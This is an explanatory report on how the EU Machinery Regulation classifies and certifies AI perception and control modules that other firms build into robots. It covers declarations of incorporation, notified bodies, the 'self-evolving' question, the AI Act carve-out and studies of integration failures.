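# Certifying AI modules that other firms build into robots and machines

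## How machinery law treats parts that another firm builds in

Many firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) for robots and industrial machines sell only parts, such as a camera with software that detects people, or a learned controller that moves an arm. Another firm builds the part into its own machine and sells the machine under its own name. Before that sale, somebody has to show that the machine is safe, and each firm has only some of the knowledge needed to do so. The developer knows what data it used and how often the software failed in tests. The builder knows how fast the machine moves, how long it takes to stop and who will be standing next to it.

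European law already has a procedure for this kind of split, although most of its wording suits mechanical assemblies better than software. The new text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. Its Annex III contains the essential requirements, the mandatory health and safety rules for design and construction that a machine must meet before a manufacturer may sell it in the EU. The manufacturer shows in a technical file that the machine meets them, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. It does this alone for most kinds of machine, but for some categories in Annex I it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised to assess products before sale.

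The module supplier is the firm that develops and sells the AI part. The integrator is the firm that builds the part into a machine, and in law it is the manufacturer of that machine, even if it never sells it. A warehouse company that puts together a robot for its own use therefore has the same duties as a firm that makes robots to sell.

### Why unfinished machines have their own category

The Regulation's basic definition of machinery covers an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than human or animal muscle, joined together for a specific application. An industrial robot arm on its own is the standard example of something that does not meet this definition. It has motors, joints and a controller, and it can break a bone, but it leaves the factory with no gripper or welding torch at its end and no assigned task. One buyer may use it to stack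 boxes behind a fence, and another to hand parts to a worker. The hazards of these uses differ so much that the arm's maker could not honestly declare either one safe.

Such an arm is partly completed machinery, an assembly that cannot in itself perform a specific application and whose only purpose is to become part of a machine. The law has a separate category for it so that the arm's maker does not have to vouch for fences and floor layouts it will never see, but someone with access to the design still has to answer for the brakes in the joints and the logic in the controller, which an integrator can hardly inspect from outside.

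An assembly that lacks only the upload of the software for its foreseen application already counts as finished machinery. So an arm maker that sells an arm with a gripper for stacking boxes, and leaves the buyer to load the stacking program, has sold a machine and has all the duties that come with selling one. It is much less clear from the wording whether a program with no hardware can be an "assembly".

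### The supplier's risk assessment and technical file

The arm maker starts with a risk assessment, just as the manufacturer of a finished machine does. It defines the product's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely an injury from each would be, and decides which risks it has to reduce. It must reduce them first by changing the design and then by adding protective measures. It may rely on warnings, training and protective equipment only for the risks that remain.

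An arm maker cannot complete this exercise, because the rest of the machine does not exist yet. Section 1.1.1 of Annex III therefore limits the supplier's duty to the requirements that are relevant to the part and can be met before it is built in. This limit can split a single requirement. Under section 1.2.1, no moving part of a machine, and no piece that the machine is holding, may fall or fly off. The arm maker can deal with the moving parts by fitting brakes that hold the joints when the power fails, but can do little about the piece, since another firm will supply the gripper. Other requirements fall wholly to the integrator, including one about control positions, which do not exist yet when the arm is supplied. An operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, unless the control system itself prevents a start while someone is there.

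The principles of safety integration in section 1.1.2 apply to every part. They are the fixed order of safety measures and the duty to consider foreseeable misuse. A supplier therefore may not leave in a hazard that it could have designed out just because the integrator can fence it off.

The Regulation does not list which requirements can wait until the part is incorporated into a machine. The supplier decides this in its own risk assessment. No notified body checks that decision before sale, because the assessment procedures in Article 25 cover machinery and related products but not partly completed machinery.

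The supplier records its work in a technical file, and Annex IV, Part B, sets the minimum contents. The file describes the part and its intended function once it is inside a machine. It contains the risk assessment, with the list of applicable essential requirements, the protective measures and, where appropriate, the remaining risks. It also includes drawings and circuit diagrams, with the explanations needed to understand them, and the standards or other technical specifications that the supplier applied. The file must have the supplier's calculations and test reports, including any research into whether an integrator can assemble the part safely, and a copy of the assembly instructions. For parts made in series, it also explains how the supplier keeps later units in conformity.

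Two entries in the file concern software. The first is the source code or programming logic of safety-related software, which the authorities can obtain if they give reasons and need it to check compliance. The second applies where sensor data control the safety-related operations of a sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous part. The supplier then describes, where appropriate, the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations, as well as the data and the development, testing and validation processes used. This entry is the closest to what an integrator would want to know about an AI module. But the supplier keeps the file available to the authorities, for at least ten years, and must supply only the declaration of incorporation and the assembly instructions with the part.

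### The declaration of incorporation

The declaration of incorporation is the supplier's signed statement of which essential requirements its part meets. European Union law prescribes the contents in Annex V, Part B:

1. The part itself: product, type, model, and batch or serial number.
2. The name and address of the manufacturer and of its authorised representative, if it has one (a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to act for it).
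3. A statement that the manufacturer issues the declaration under its sole responsibility.
4. The object of the declaration, in enough detail to trace it, with a colour image if necessary.
5. A sentence declaring which essential requirements of Annex III the supplier has applied and fulfilled, and that it has drawn up the technical file. Where appropriate, a further sentence declares conformity with other EU product law.
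6. The harmonised standards, common specifications or other technical specifications that the supplier applied, with dates. Harmonised standards are European standards that give a presumption of conformity once the EU has published their references. A supplier that applied only parts of a standard has to name the parts.
7. An undertaking to send the national authorities relevant information on the part if they make a reasoned request, including the method of sending it, without prejudice to the supplier's intellectual property rights.
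8. A statement that nobody may put the part into service until the final machinery has a declaration of conformity.
9. Additional information, followed by place, date, name, function and signature.

In a declaration of conformity, the manufacturer of a finished machine states without qualification that the machine complies with the law. An arm maker instead names the particular essential requirements that the arm fulfils, and the integrator has to work out which ones remain. The arm maker's form has no separate line for requirements that the supplier considered but left to the integrator, though a careful supplier can list them under "additional information". It also has no line for the conditions under which the fulfilled requirements stay fulfilled, which belong in the assembly instructions.

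The statement about putting into service is in effect a ban. An arm has no declaration of conformity and no CE mark under the Regulation, so a firm that fitted a gripper, bolted the arm to the floor and began production would be running a machine that nobody had assessed as a whole. "Putting into service" means the first use for the intended purpose, which seems to allow trial runs while the integrator is still testing.

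The supplier assumes responsibility for the part's compliance by drawing up the declaration, and must keep the declaration up to date. If it later has reason to believe that the part does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must also inform the authorities if there is a risk. Its duties after the sale are lighter than those of a machine manufacturer, which must, where the risks call for it, test samples of products already on the market and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints. Article 11, which sets out the duties of suppliers of partly completed machinery, contains no such requirement.

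### The assembly instructions

The supplier states its conditions in the assembly instructions. Annex XI requires the supplier to describe what an integrator has to do to build the part in correctly and end up with a machine that does not endanger anyone. It also lists minimum contents, each required only where relevant. For a robot arm, the supplier explains how to attach the arm and to what kind of base, how much it weighs, which tools may go on the end and under what conditions it stays stable. The instructions also cover noise and vibration, maintenance, spare parts that affect safety, and what to do after an accident, a breakdown or a blockage. They identify the essential requirements that apply to the arm and warn against wrong uses "that experience has shown might occur".

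Hardly any of this was written with software in mind. No item mentions lighting, camera height, computing hardware or the range of people in the training data. A module supplier still has to disclose any of these on which safety depends, because the list is a minimum and the general duty covers every such condition, but it has no headings to follow. The warnings from experience will also be limited for a product that has been on sale for only a few months.

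The instructions must be in a language the integrator can easily understand and must include the declaration of incorporation or a link to it. They may be digital, but the supplier must then keep them online for at least ten years and provide a free paper copy if the integrator requests one at the time of purchase. They must also include the information the integrator needs for its own user instructions, so that people near the machine can learn about any limits the supplier knows of.

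### What the integrator has to do

The integrator carries out a second risk assessment, for the whole machine. The steps are the same, but the arm now has a gripper, a load, a speed and a location, which create hazards that the arm maker could not foresee. For example, the arm's elbow may swing into the gap between a shelf and a worker. The integrator goes through all of Annex III. Where the supplier has declared a requirement fulfilled, the integrator has to make sure that the supplier's conditions hold in its own machine. The integrator has to fulfil all other requirements itself.

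The integrator then compiles its own technical file under Annex IV, Part A, which includes the supplier's declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. Next, it carries out the conformity assessment. For any category outside Annex I, this is internal production control, which involves no outside body. The integrator then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and writes the instructions for use. The mark has to be on the machine before the integrator sells it or puts it into service.

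By making the declaration of conformity, the integrator assumes responsibility for the compliance of the whole machine, including bought-in parts. If the brakes in the arm do not hold, the arm maker has breached its own duty, and the integrator has sold a machine that does not comply, even if it followed the assembly instructions exactly.

### From the Directive to the Regulation

As of early December 2026, these articles do not apply yet. The older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, has applied since 29 December 2009, according to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024). The Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. (The first printing gave 14 January, a miscalculation that the EU corrected within days, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.) Unlike the Directive, which takes effect through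 national laws, the Regulation will apply directly in every member state.

The Regulation keeps the Directive's procedure for partly completed machinery, including the declaration of incorporation and the assembly instructions. Products placed on the market under the Directive before 20 January 2027 may still be sold. An integrator that finishes a robot in the spring of 2027 may therefore have an arm whose declaration refers to Annex I of the Directive, while the robot itself has to meet Annex III of the Regulation. The integrator will have to work out how the requirements in the two annexes correspond. A correlation table at the end of the Regulation matches the old annexes with the new.

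The Regulation is also changing before it starts to apply. An amendment of July 2026, which IBF Solutions reproduces, exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In exchange, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A module supplier that signs a declaration in 2027 may be declaring against a list of requirements that will soon grow. No harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation, but the existing essential requirements still apply in full, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* points out.

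A smaller change would make the declaration of incorporation digital. The Regulation now lets a supplier provide it on paper or online. Under the June 2026 compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), the supplier would have to draw it up digitally and provide a web address or machine-readable code that links directly to it. In CEMA's *Joint Press Release Machinery sector on Omnibus IV* (2026), machinery makers had objected that an earlier draft gave every other affected sector 24 months to adapt and theirs none.

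### AI modules and safety functions

A perception module is software, with or without its own sensor, that turns sensor data into information about the surroundings. For example, it might take in images or distance measurements and output a list of people and their positions many times a second. The module doesn't move anything itself, so its errors cause harm through how the rest of the machine uses this output. If the module misses a person, the machine does not slow down. False detections make the machine stop unnecessarily, and after enough of these stops somebody may be tempted to switch the detection off.

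A policy module is a learned controller. It takes in observations, such as camera images and joint angles, and sometimes an instruction in words, and outputs movement commands. Its developer trains it, for instance on recordings of people steering a robot arm, instead of programming each movement. The code contains no limit on speed or reach unless someone adds one separately.

A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase risk. An example is stopping a robot's wheels when a person comes too close. Picking a bottle off a shelf is not a safety function, even though the arm may well hit someone while doing it, because nobody loses any protection if the pick fails. A part, including software, is a safety component if a firm sells it separately to fulfil a safety function, its failure endangers people, and the machine could run without it or with a normal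 component in its place.

The standard ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e, for how reliably a control system carries out a safety function. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which is below one in a million for level d and below one in ten million for level e. The integrator's risk assessment determines which level a function needs. The level applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes, and the probabilities add up along it. If a person detector, a safety controller and a set of brakes each have a dangerous failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, each is within the range for level d, but the sum is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c. The figure mainly covers hardware faults and leaves out the case in which every component works as designed but the software does not recognise a person crouching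 behind a trolley.

### A warehouse robot with two bought-in modules

Suppose Firm A sells a perception module that detects people, and Firm B sells a picking policy that uses camera images of a shelf to move a robot arm and grasp the item a customer has ordered. Firm C buys both modules for a wheeled robot with an arm, which works in a warehouse alongside people. C uses A's module to slow the robot when someone is near and stop it when they come closer, and B's policy to pick items. As the integrator, C signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

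A and B finished their products before C's robot existed, and they have never dealt with each other. Suppose that B's policy, when reaching for a high shelf, sometimes lifts the arm in front of A's camera. Neither module is faulty. A may have tested only with a clear view, and B had no reason to think about any camera other than its own. C is the only firm with both sets of documents, and it will look for this problem in them only if A has written down that the camera needs a clear view.

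The documents C can expect depend on how the law classifies the two products. If A's module is partly completed machinery, it comes with a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. If it is a safety component, A has to sign a declaration of conformity and affix its own CE mark, possibly after a notified body has assessed the module.

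## Deciding which legal category an AI module falls into

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an AI module may be a safety component, partly completed machinery, or an ordinary component of another firm's product. The supplier of a safety component has nearly all the duties of a machine manufacturer. The Regulation does not cover ordinary components, so their suppliers owe the integrator nothing under machinery law, not even a declaration or instructions. The integrator has to obtain any information it wants by contract.

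### Working through the definitions

Article 3 contains the definitions but no order in which to apply them. The following order avoids most dead ends:

1. Does the firm supply the product for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity? If not, it has no supplier's duties under the Regulation, and an integrator that uses the product has to treat it as its own work.
2. Does the product have a drive and moving parts, and can it perform a specific application, or could it do so once someone connects it on site or uploads its software? If so, it is machinery.
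3. Does the supplier sell the product independently, and has it designed or intended the product for a safety function? Would a failure endanger people? Could the machine run without the product, or with a normal component in its place? If the answer to all of these is yes, the product is a safety component, even if it consists only of software.
4. Is the product an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself, and is its only purpose to become part of a machine? If so, it is partly completed machinery.
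5. If none of these descriptions fits, the product is an ordinary component, and the Regulation applies only to the machine that it ends up in.

A camera unit with built-in detection software might meet the tests in both step 3 and step 4. The safety test comes first because of Recital 19 of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the adopted Machinery Regulation. This recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, treats software as a safety component if it performs a safety function and a firm sells it independently.

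The supplier has some control over the module's legal category, since a safety component must be "designed or intended" for a safety function. If Firm A sells its detector for counting visitors in shops, Firm C cannot turn it into a safety component by connecting it to a robot's brakes. C would be relying on an ordinary component to protect people, and would have to show by itself that the component was good enough. But A could hardly deny a safety purpose if its brochure showed a robot stopping in front of a child. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which concern the AI Act, base the intended purpose on the supplier's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A machinery inspector would probably check the same documents.

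### Person-detection software sold separately

A's detector, sold for stopping robots, is easy to classify as a safety component. Stopping is a protective measure, the robot could run over a person the software misses, and the robot could still drive without the software, though dangerously.

Annex I determines whether A may carry out the conformity assessment alone. For products in Part A of that annex, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body. Item 5 of Part A covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems that behave this way and ensure safety functions, if nobody has placed those systems on the market independently. Under item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded systems, and the manufacturer can assess the rest of the machine as usual.

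For products in Part B, the manufacturer can do without a notified body only if it follows harmonised standards that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant essential requirements. Item 15 of Part B covers protective devices designed to detect people. A's software probably belongs there even if its behaviour is not self-evolving, because recital 19 extends the notion of a safety component to "digital devices". Since no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation, A can hardly meet that condition for Part B products, so for now it should expect to need a notified body whichever part applies.

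A can choose between three routes. In a type-examination (module B), the body examines the design, and A then uses internal control to ensure that every copy matches the approved type (module C). Under full quality assurance (module H), the body approves and monitors A's quality system. Under unit verification (module G), the body examines an individual product, which suits a firm that builds one robot for its own warehouse better than a firm that sells thousands of copies of a program. On all three routes, the body's identification number follows the CE mark, so C can tell from the mark whether anyone other than A has assessed the detector.

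The compulsory assessment may not be permanent. Under Article 6, a category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods leave some uncertainty. The Commission can move a category to Part B once such reasons no longer apply.

### The same function inside an unfinished robot arm

Suppose an arm maker builds a learned person detector into the arm's controller and sells the arm, without a gripper, as partly completed machinery. The detector does not count as a safety component, because the arm maker does not sell it independently. Item 6 does not apply to the arm either, because it covers machinery and the arm is not yet machinery. The arm maker signs the declaration of incorporation on its own, so the detector can reach the integrator without the outside assessment that the same software would have needed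 if sold separately.

The assessment comes later, once the integrator finishes the machine. The machine then contains an embedded safety system that nobody has sold independently, and if that system counts as self-evolving, the integrator must take it to a notified body. The body will want to see the training data, the test results and the design of the network, but the arm maker doesn't have to share any of these with its customers. An integrator that buys the arm without first securing access to this material may be unable to complete the assessment.

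An arm maker can spare its customers this trouble by also selling the detector as a safety component, with its own certificate. According to recital 54, a machine should not need a second certification solely because it contains a safety component that a notified body has already assessed.

### A picking policy with no safety function

Firm B's picking policy has no safety function and no moving parts, so it is neither a safety component nor a machine. It could be partly completed machinery only if a program can be "an assembly".

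There is some case for treating a policy as partly completed machinery. The definition of that category does not repeat the requirement that machinery have linked parts, at least one of which moves. It also refers to an assembly that is "not yet machinery", which is broader than the old Directive's "almost machinery". A policy fits the rest of the definition well, since it can do nothing by itself and its only purpose is to go into a machine.

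The arguments against treating B's downloadable policy as partly completed machinery are better, however. The legislators expressly included digital components and software in the definition of a safety component but mentioned neither in the definition of partly completed machinery. Under the definition of machinery, software is something that people upload to an assembly. Recital 21 describes partly completed machinery as a product that needs "further construction", and the supplier has to mark the year of construction on it. B's policy is therefore most likely an ordinary component. If B supplied it on a computer with cameras attached, the package would look more like an assembly, but it would still be far from a machine.

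Oddly, the maker of a bare arm has to carry out a risk assessment and write assembly instructions, while the firm whose software controls where the arm goes has to do neither, even though that software can make the arm hit someone. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires that errors in the logic of a control system do not lead to hazardous situations, and C alone has to show that its robot meets this requirement. B can still write a document with the same contents as assembly instructions, and C would be wise to make one a condition of the purchase.

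If an arm maker sells an arm and gripper that lack only B's policy, however, the product already counts as machinery. Recital 19 describes the machine's conformity assessment as covering the missing software, so the arm maker has to assess the arm and the policy together. It cannot sign a declaration of conformity for the arm alone and leave the policy to the buyer.

### A policy that the supplier gives away

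The Regulation covers products that a firm supplies commercially, even if it charges nothing for them. A plain picking policy is an ordinary component regardless of what the supplier charges for it.

If a free policy has a safety function, for instance because its developer advertises that it stops the arm when a hand comes near, the developer's duties depend on whether it publishes the policy commercially. A company that publishes such a policy to attract customers to its paid services is probably acting commercially. If the policy meets the other conditions for a safety component, the company has to assess it and provide a declaration of conformity, as it would for a paid product. A university group that publishes the same policy outside any commercial activity doesn't have these duties. An integrator that downloads the group's policy gets no legal documents with it and has to answer for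 the policy as if it had trained the network itself.

### One network that drives the robot and avoids people

A single network may turn camera images into wheel commands, having learned both to reach a destination and to steer around people. The robot would not move without this network, so the network can be a safety component only if normal components could replace it.

Annex II, an indicative list of safety components, includes valves with additional failure detection for controlling dangerous movements. A hydraulic press needs a valve, but it would also run with a plain one. Similarly, the network can be a safety component if the robot could drive with an ordinary route-following program, as a wheeled warehouse robot nearly always could. For an arm that handles thousands of unfamiliar objects, there may be no conventional program that does the job. The only conceivable substitute would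 then be another network, trained without regard for people, and it is unclear whether that would be a "normal component".

If the network fails this test, item 5 of Annex I does not apply, because it covers only safety components, but item 6 can still apply to the finished robot. Item 6 leaves out systems that a firm has placed on the market independently, as the supplier of this network appears to have done. However, "placing on the market" means the first supply of a product within the scope of the Regulation, and an ordinary component is not such a product, so legally nobody has placed the network on the market. Recital 54 supports this result, since it calls for outside assessment whether or not a firm has sold the safety component independently. On this reading, the supplier goes to the notified body if the network is a safety component, and the integrator goes if it is not.

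### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Most suppliers train a network before selling it, fix its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and deliver the same frozen model to every customer. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and it is far from obvious that a frozen model has any.

Intertek argues in *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025) that frozen models should be included, because the dangers come from how a network acquires its behaviour and remain when the learning stops. On this view, pre-trained networks count, as do policies that a developer has trained by trial and error and then frozen. Intertek is a testing and certification company and stands to gain from a wide reading. It refers to "expert interpretations" but names no experts.

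The argument still has some support in the recitals. Recital 54 justifies the outside assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems, and a frozen network is just as dependent on its data, and just as opaque, as one that is still learning. Also, if items 5 and 6 covered only safety functions that keep learning in use, they would apply to almost nothing, because hardly anyone could sell such a function. Section 1.2.1 forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

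The narrow reading starts from the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", since a frozen model does not evolve. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that evolution means change after the sale. If every learned model counted, the legislators could have written "using machine learning approaches" and left out "self-evolving". The drafting history also supports the narrow reading, though less clearly. The original proposal, on which the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) commented, would have required outside assessment of "software and AI system ensuring safety functions". The final text is narrower, but the legislators may only have wanted to leave out conventional software.

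Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, comes close to the narrow reading in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) but takes no position on frozen models. Mahler reads the phrase as a term for self-learning, gives the example of a robot that learns from past encounters to avoid obstacles better, and worries that such a robot might start to behave in ways its initial risk assessment did not cover. A frozen model cannot change in this way, although its assessment may have been wrong from the start.

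Both sides can cite recital 55, which excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen model can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour, so it meets only half of the description. The narrow reading fits the wording somewhat better, though the wide one makes more sense of the legislators' stated reasons.

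The choice of reading matters more for some products than for others. The following table shows this for frozen models, assuming that the machine is not in Annex I for some other reason.

| Frozen model | If frozen models count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector sold separately | Supplier needs a notified body | Supplier needs a notified body until harmonised standards cover the detector fully |
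| Person detector that the integrator trains for its own machine, or buys inside an unfinished arm | Integrator needs a notified body for the detector | Integrator assesses the whole machine alone |
| Other learned safety software sold separately, such as a program that stops a lift truck before it tips | Supplier needs a notified body | Supplier assesses it alone, unless it counts as a logic unit (Part B, item 17) |

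Under the narrow reading, an integrator could avoid outside assessment by training its own detector instead of buying one from a specialist, a result that probably no one intended.

The phrase also appears in section 1.2.1, in the requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software ensures safety functions, the systems must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer keeps this data for one year. If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, these requirements do not apply to B's picking policy, and C has only the general requirements for control systems to follow.

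The Commission's official guide could settle much of this in practice, even though it would not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes the progress of the Commission's guide up to 11 November 2026. An editorial group has worked on the Commission's guide since January 2025, and one of its subgroups deals with AI-based safety functions and software as a safety component. In April 2026, the Commission's expert group on machinery decided to focus the guide on cybersecurity and AI. The expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November, but these cover protection against corruption and the safety of control systems, seats and restraints, vibrations, and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission plans to publish the whole guide before the end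 of 2026 but has not given a date.

The Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, so suppliers may have to choose a reading before the guide appears. For safety functions, it is prudent to plan for the wide reading. Consulting a notified body unnecessarily wastes time and money, but a supplier that wrongly skips this step may have to withdraw a product that its customers have already built into their own machines.

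### How machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

Under the rules in place until July 2026, a learned safety component would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk rules apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. For products covered by the laws in Section B, the requirements come from the law on the product concerned, and only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply.

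One of these is Article 6(1), under which an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or a product itself, and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. In draft guidelines written before the July change, the European Commission treats both parts of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I as requiring one, even where a manufacturer could assess its product itself by following harmonised standards. A's detector is therefore high-risk whether or not frozen models count as self-evolving. The Commission's example of a safety component is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot.

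The AI Act also defines a safety component more widely, to include parts without a safety function if their failure endangers people or property. B's picking policy could fit that definition, but it would still not be high-risk by itself, because Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists nothing like it. If C has trained its own person detector and the robot falls under item 6 as a result, the policy's position is a little less certain. But item 6 applies "in respect only of those systems", which should exclude the policy.

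The Commission's additions to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation have to reflect Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also have to reflect the Act's articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the text and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would have to adopt it by about the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

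Until the additions apply, manufacturers have only the existing essential requirements to follow, none of which deals specifically with, for example, the quality of training data. A high-risk system that complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act will be presumed to conform to the Annex III requirements for such systems until equivalent standards exist under the Machinery Regulation. This is of limited use at present because the AI Act's standards are also late, which was one reason for postponing its high-risk rules.

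The move appeals to industry because manufacturers could follow a single procedure. EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks in Europe, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the machine under the Machinery Regulation. It adds that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes and how well the Commission adapts the requirements to machines. The move does not resolve an older industry complaint about compulsory outside assessment, which DIGITALEUROPE described in 2021 as a departure from established practice. Part A of Annex I still requires such assessment.

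Trade unions have more reason to worry about the provisions the Commission need not carry over. These include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, and Article 25, which covers written agreements between suppliers and the firms that build in their AI. Unless national law or the Commission's text fills the gap, a warehouse worker will have no right under the AI Act to learn that a nearby robot relies on a neural network to detect people.

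### The United Kingdom and the United States

Great Britain kept the scheme of the old Machinery Directive when the UK left the EU. Its Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 require a declaration of incorporation for partly completed machinery. They list devices that detect people among the products that need closer assessment, but have no entry for machine learning, so a supplier does not have to work out what "self-evolving" means. A supplier of a listed device needs an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, unless it follows recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers bring British rules closer to newer EU law. Northern Ireland still follows EU machinery law under the Windsor Framework.

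The United States has no federal equivalent of the CE mark for machinery and no legal category for unfinished machines. Federal safety law mainly regulates employers, who must protect workers from recognised serious hazards and follow the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's machine-guarding rules. Robot makers and integrators divide the safety work largely by following a voluntary standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06. An American firm can generally sell a learned person detector domestically for use in factory robots without an outside assessment of how well it detects people, although customers may insist on one and the firm may be sued if someone gets hurt.

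## Where the integration of bought-in components has failed

Whatever a module's legal category, the integrator needs to know the module's interface assumptions. These are the conditions on the machine, its surroundings or its users that must hold for the module to perform as stated, such as a clear view in front of Firm A's camera. Accident records show fairly well what can happen when such a condition fails, but not how often these failures occur. Hardly any records concern learned modules in machinery, so most of the evidence comes from older control systems, spacecraft, aircraft and cars.

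### Studies that count causes

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for safety at work, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and classified the primary cause of each by project phase. The analysis dates from 1995, and the second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept it unchanged. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the shares as 44% for inadequate specification, 20% for changes after commissioning, 15% for design and implementation, 15% for operation and maintenance, and 6% for installation and commissioning. These percentages must correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents. So 22 of the failures were already present when the equipment went into operation, and in 15 of those the specification of what the system had to do was wrong or incomplete.

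The 44% applies only to the incidents HSE chose, not to control systems in general. HSE wanted to show that straightforward precautions prevent such incidents, which probably influenced its choice of cases. One incident more or less would change any of the shares by about three percentage points. All the incidents are more than thirty years old.

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. All had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made that mistake likely.

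In about half of the errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software performed a function incorrectly, mainly because somebody had misunderstood a requirement or never identified it. Interface faults, where the software interacted wrongly with another part of the system, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the software developers and other teams, rather than from misunderstandings within a team. The developers often had no documentation of how the hardware behaved. According to a software textbook from Packt, 44% of the safety-related errors came from misunderstood interfaces and from missing requirements for robustness, such as what the software should do when an expected input does not arrive.

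Two spacecraft are a narrow basis for conclusions about industrial machines. But the teams on each were building the same spacecraft, whereas Firms A and B have never dealt with each other. Separate firms would probably have more of these misunderstandings, though Lutz's data cannot show this. In a later internal review at NASA (2013), engineers likewise traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of a function or interface, not to coding errors.

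Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examined 189 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft in flight. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 44 of them, and 11 of these changes introduced new requirements. Seven of the 11 dealt with rare events, such as debris that kept a spacecraft from determining its position, and four compensated for hardware problems. None corrected a requirement that had been wrong, which Lutz and Mikulski take as a sign that testing before launch removes most mistakes in the requirements. An integrator that tests its finished machine as thoroughly can hope for the same, but it will still be exposed to rare situations that neither it nor its suppliers thought of.

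*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by NASA's Lorraine Prokop, classifies 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace. Of these, 85% involved wrong output and only 15% involved software that stopped or lagged badly. This matters to integrators because a watchdog timer, a simple circuit or program, reacts only when signals stop arriving. If a person detector keeps sending an empty list of people thirty times a second, the timer will not react.

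Prokop also judges that additional code, typically for a situation nobody had anticipated, could have averted 40% of the incidents. This figure is uncertain. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), an earlier version with 47 incidents, put the share at 30%. That is about 14 incidents, against 22 in the larger set, so either all eight incidents added later were of this kind or Prokop reclassified some of the old ones. Prokop calls the judgement subjective, and missing code is always easier to identify after an accident.

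### Robot injuries

The largest study of robot injury claims so far covers the US state of Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's insurance database for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle). Three reviewers read the 2,399 matching claims and kept 1,076 as robot-related. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the total cost.

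Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, and overexertion, for example while loading parts, caused another 21%. At least 87% of the claims involved robots on a fixed base, and only 6% involved mobile ones. The study classifies three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but its definition includes applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, so many of these robots were probably ordinary industrial ones. Yearly claims fell by about half over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible but can't be established from the falling count alone.

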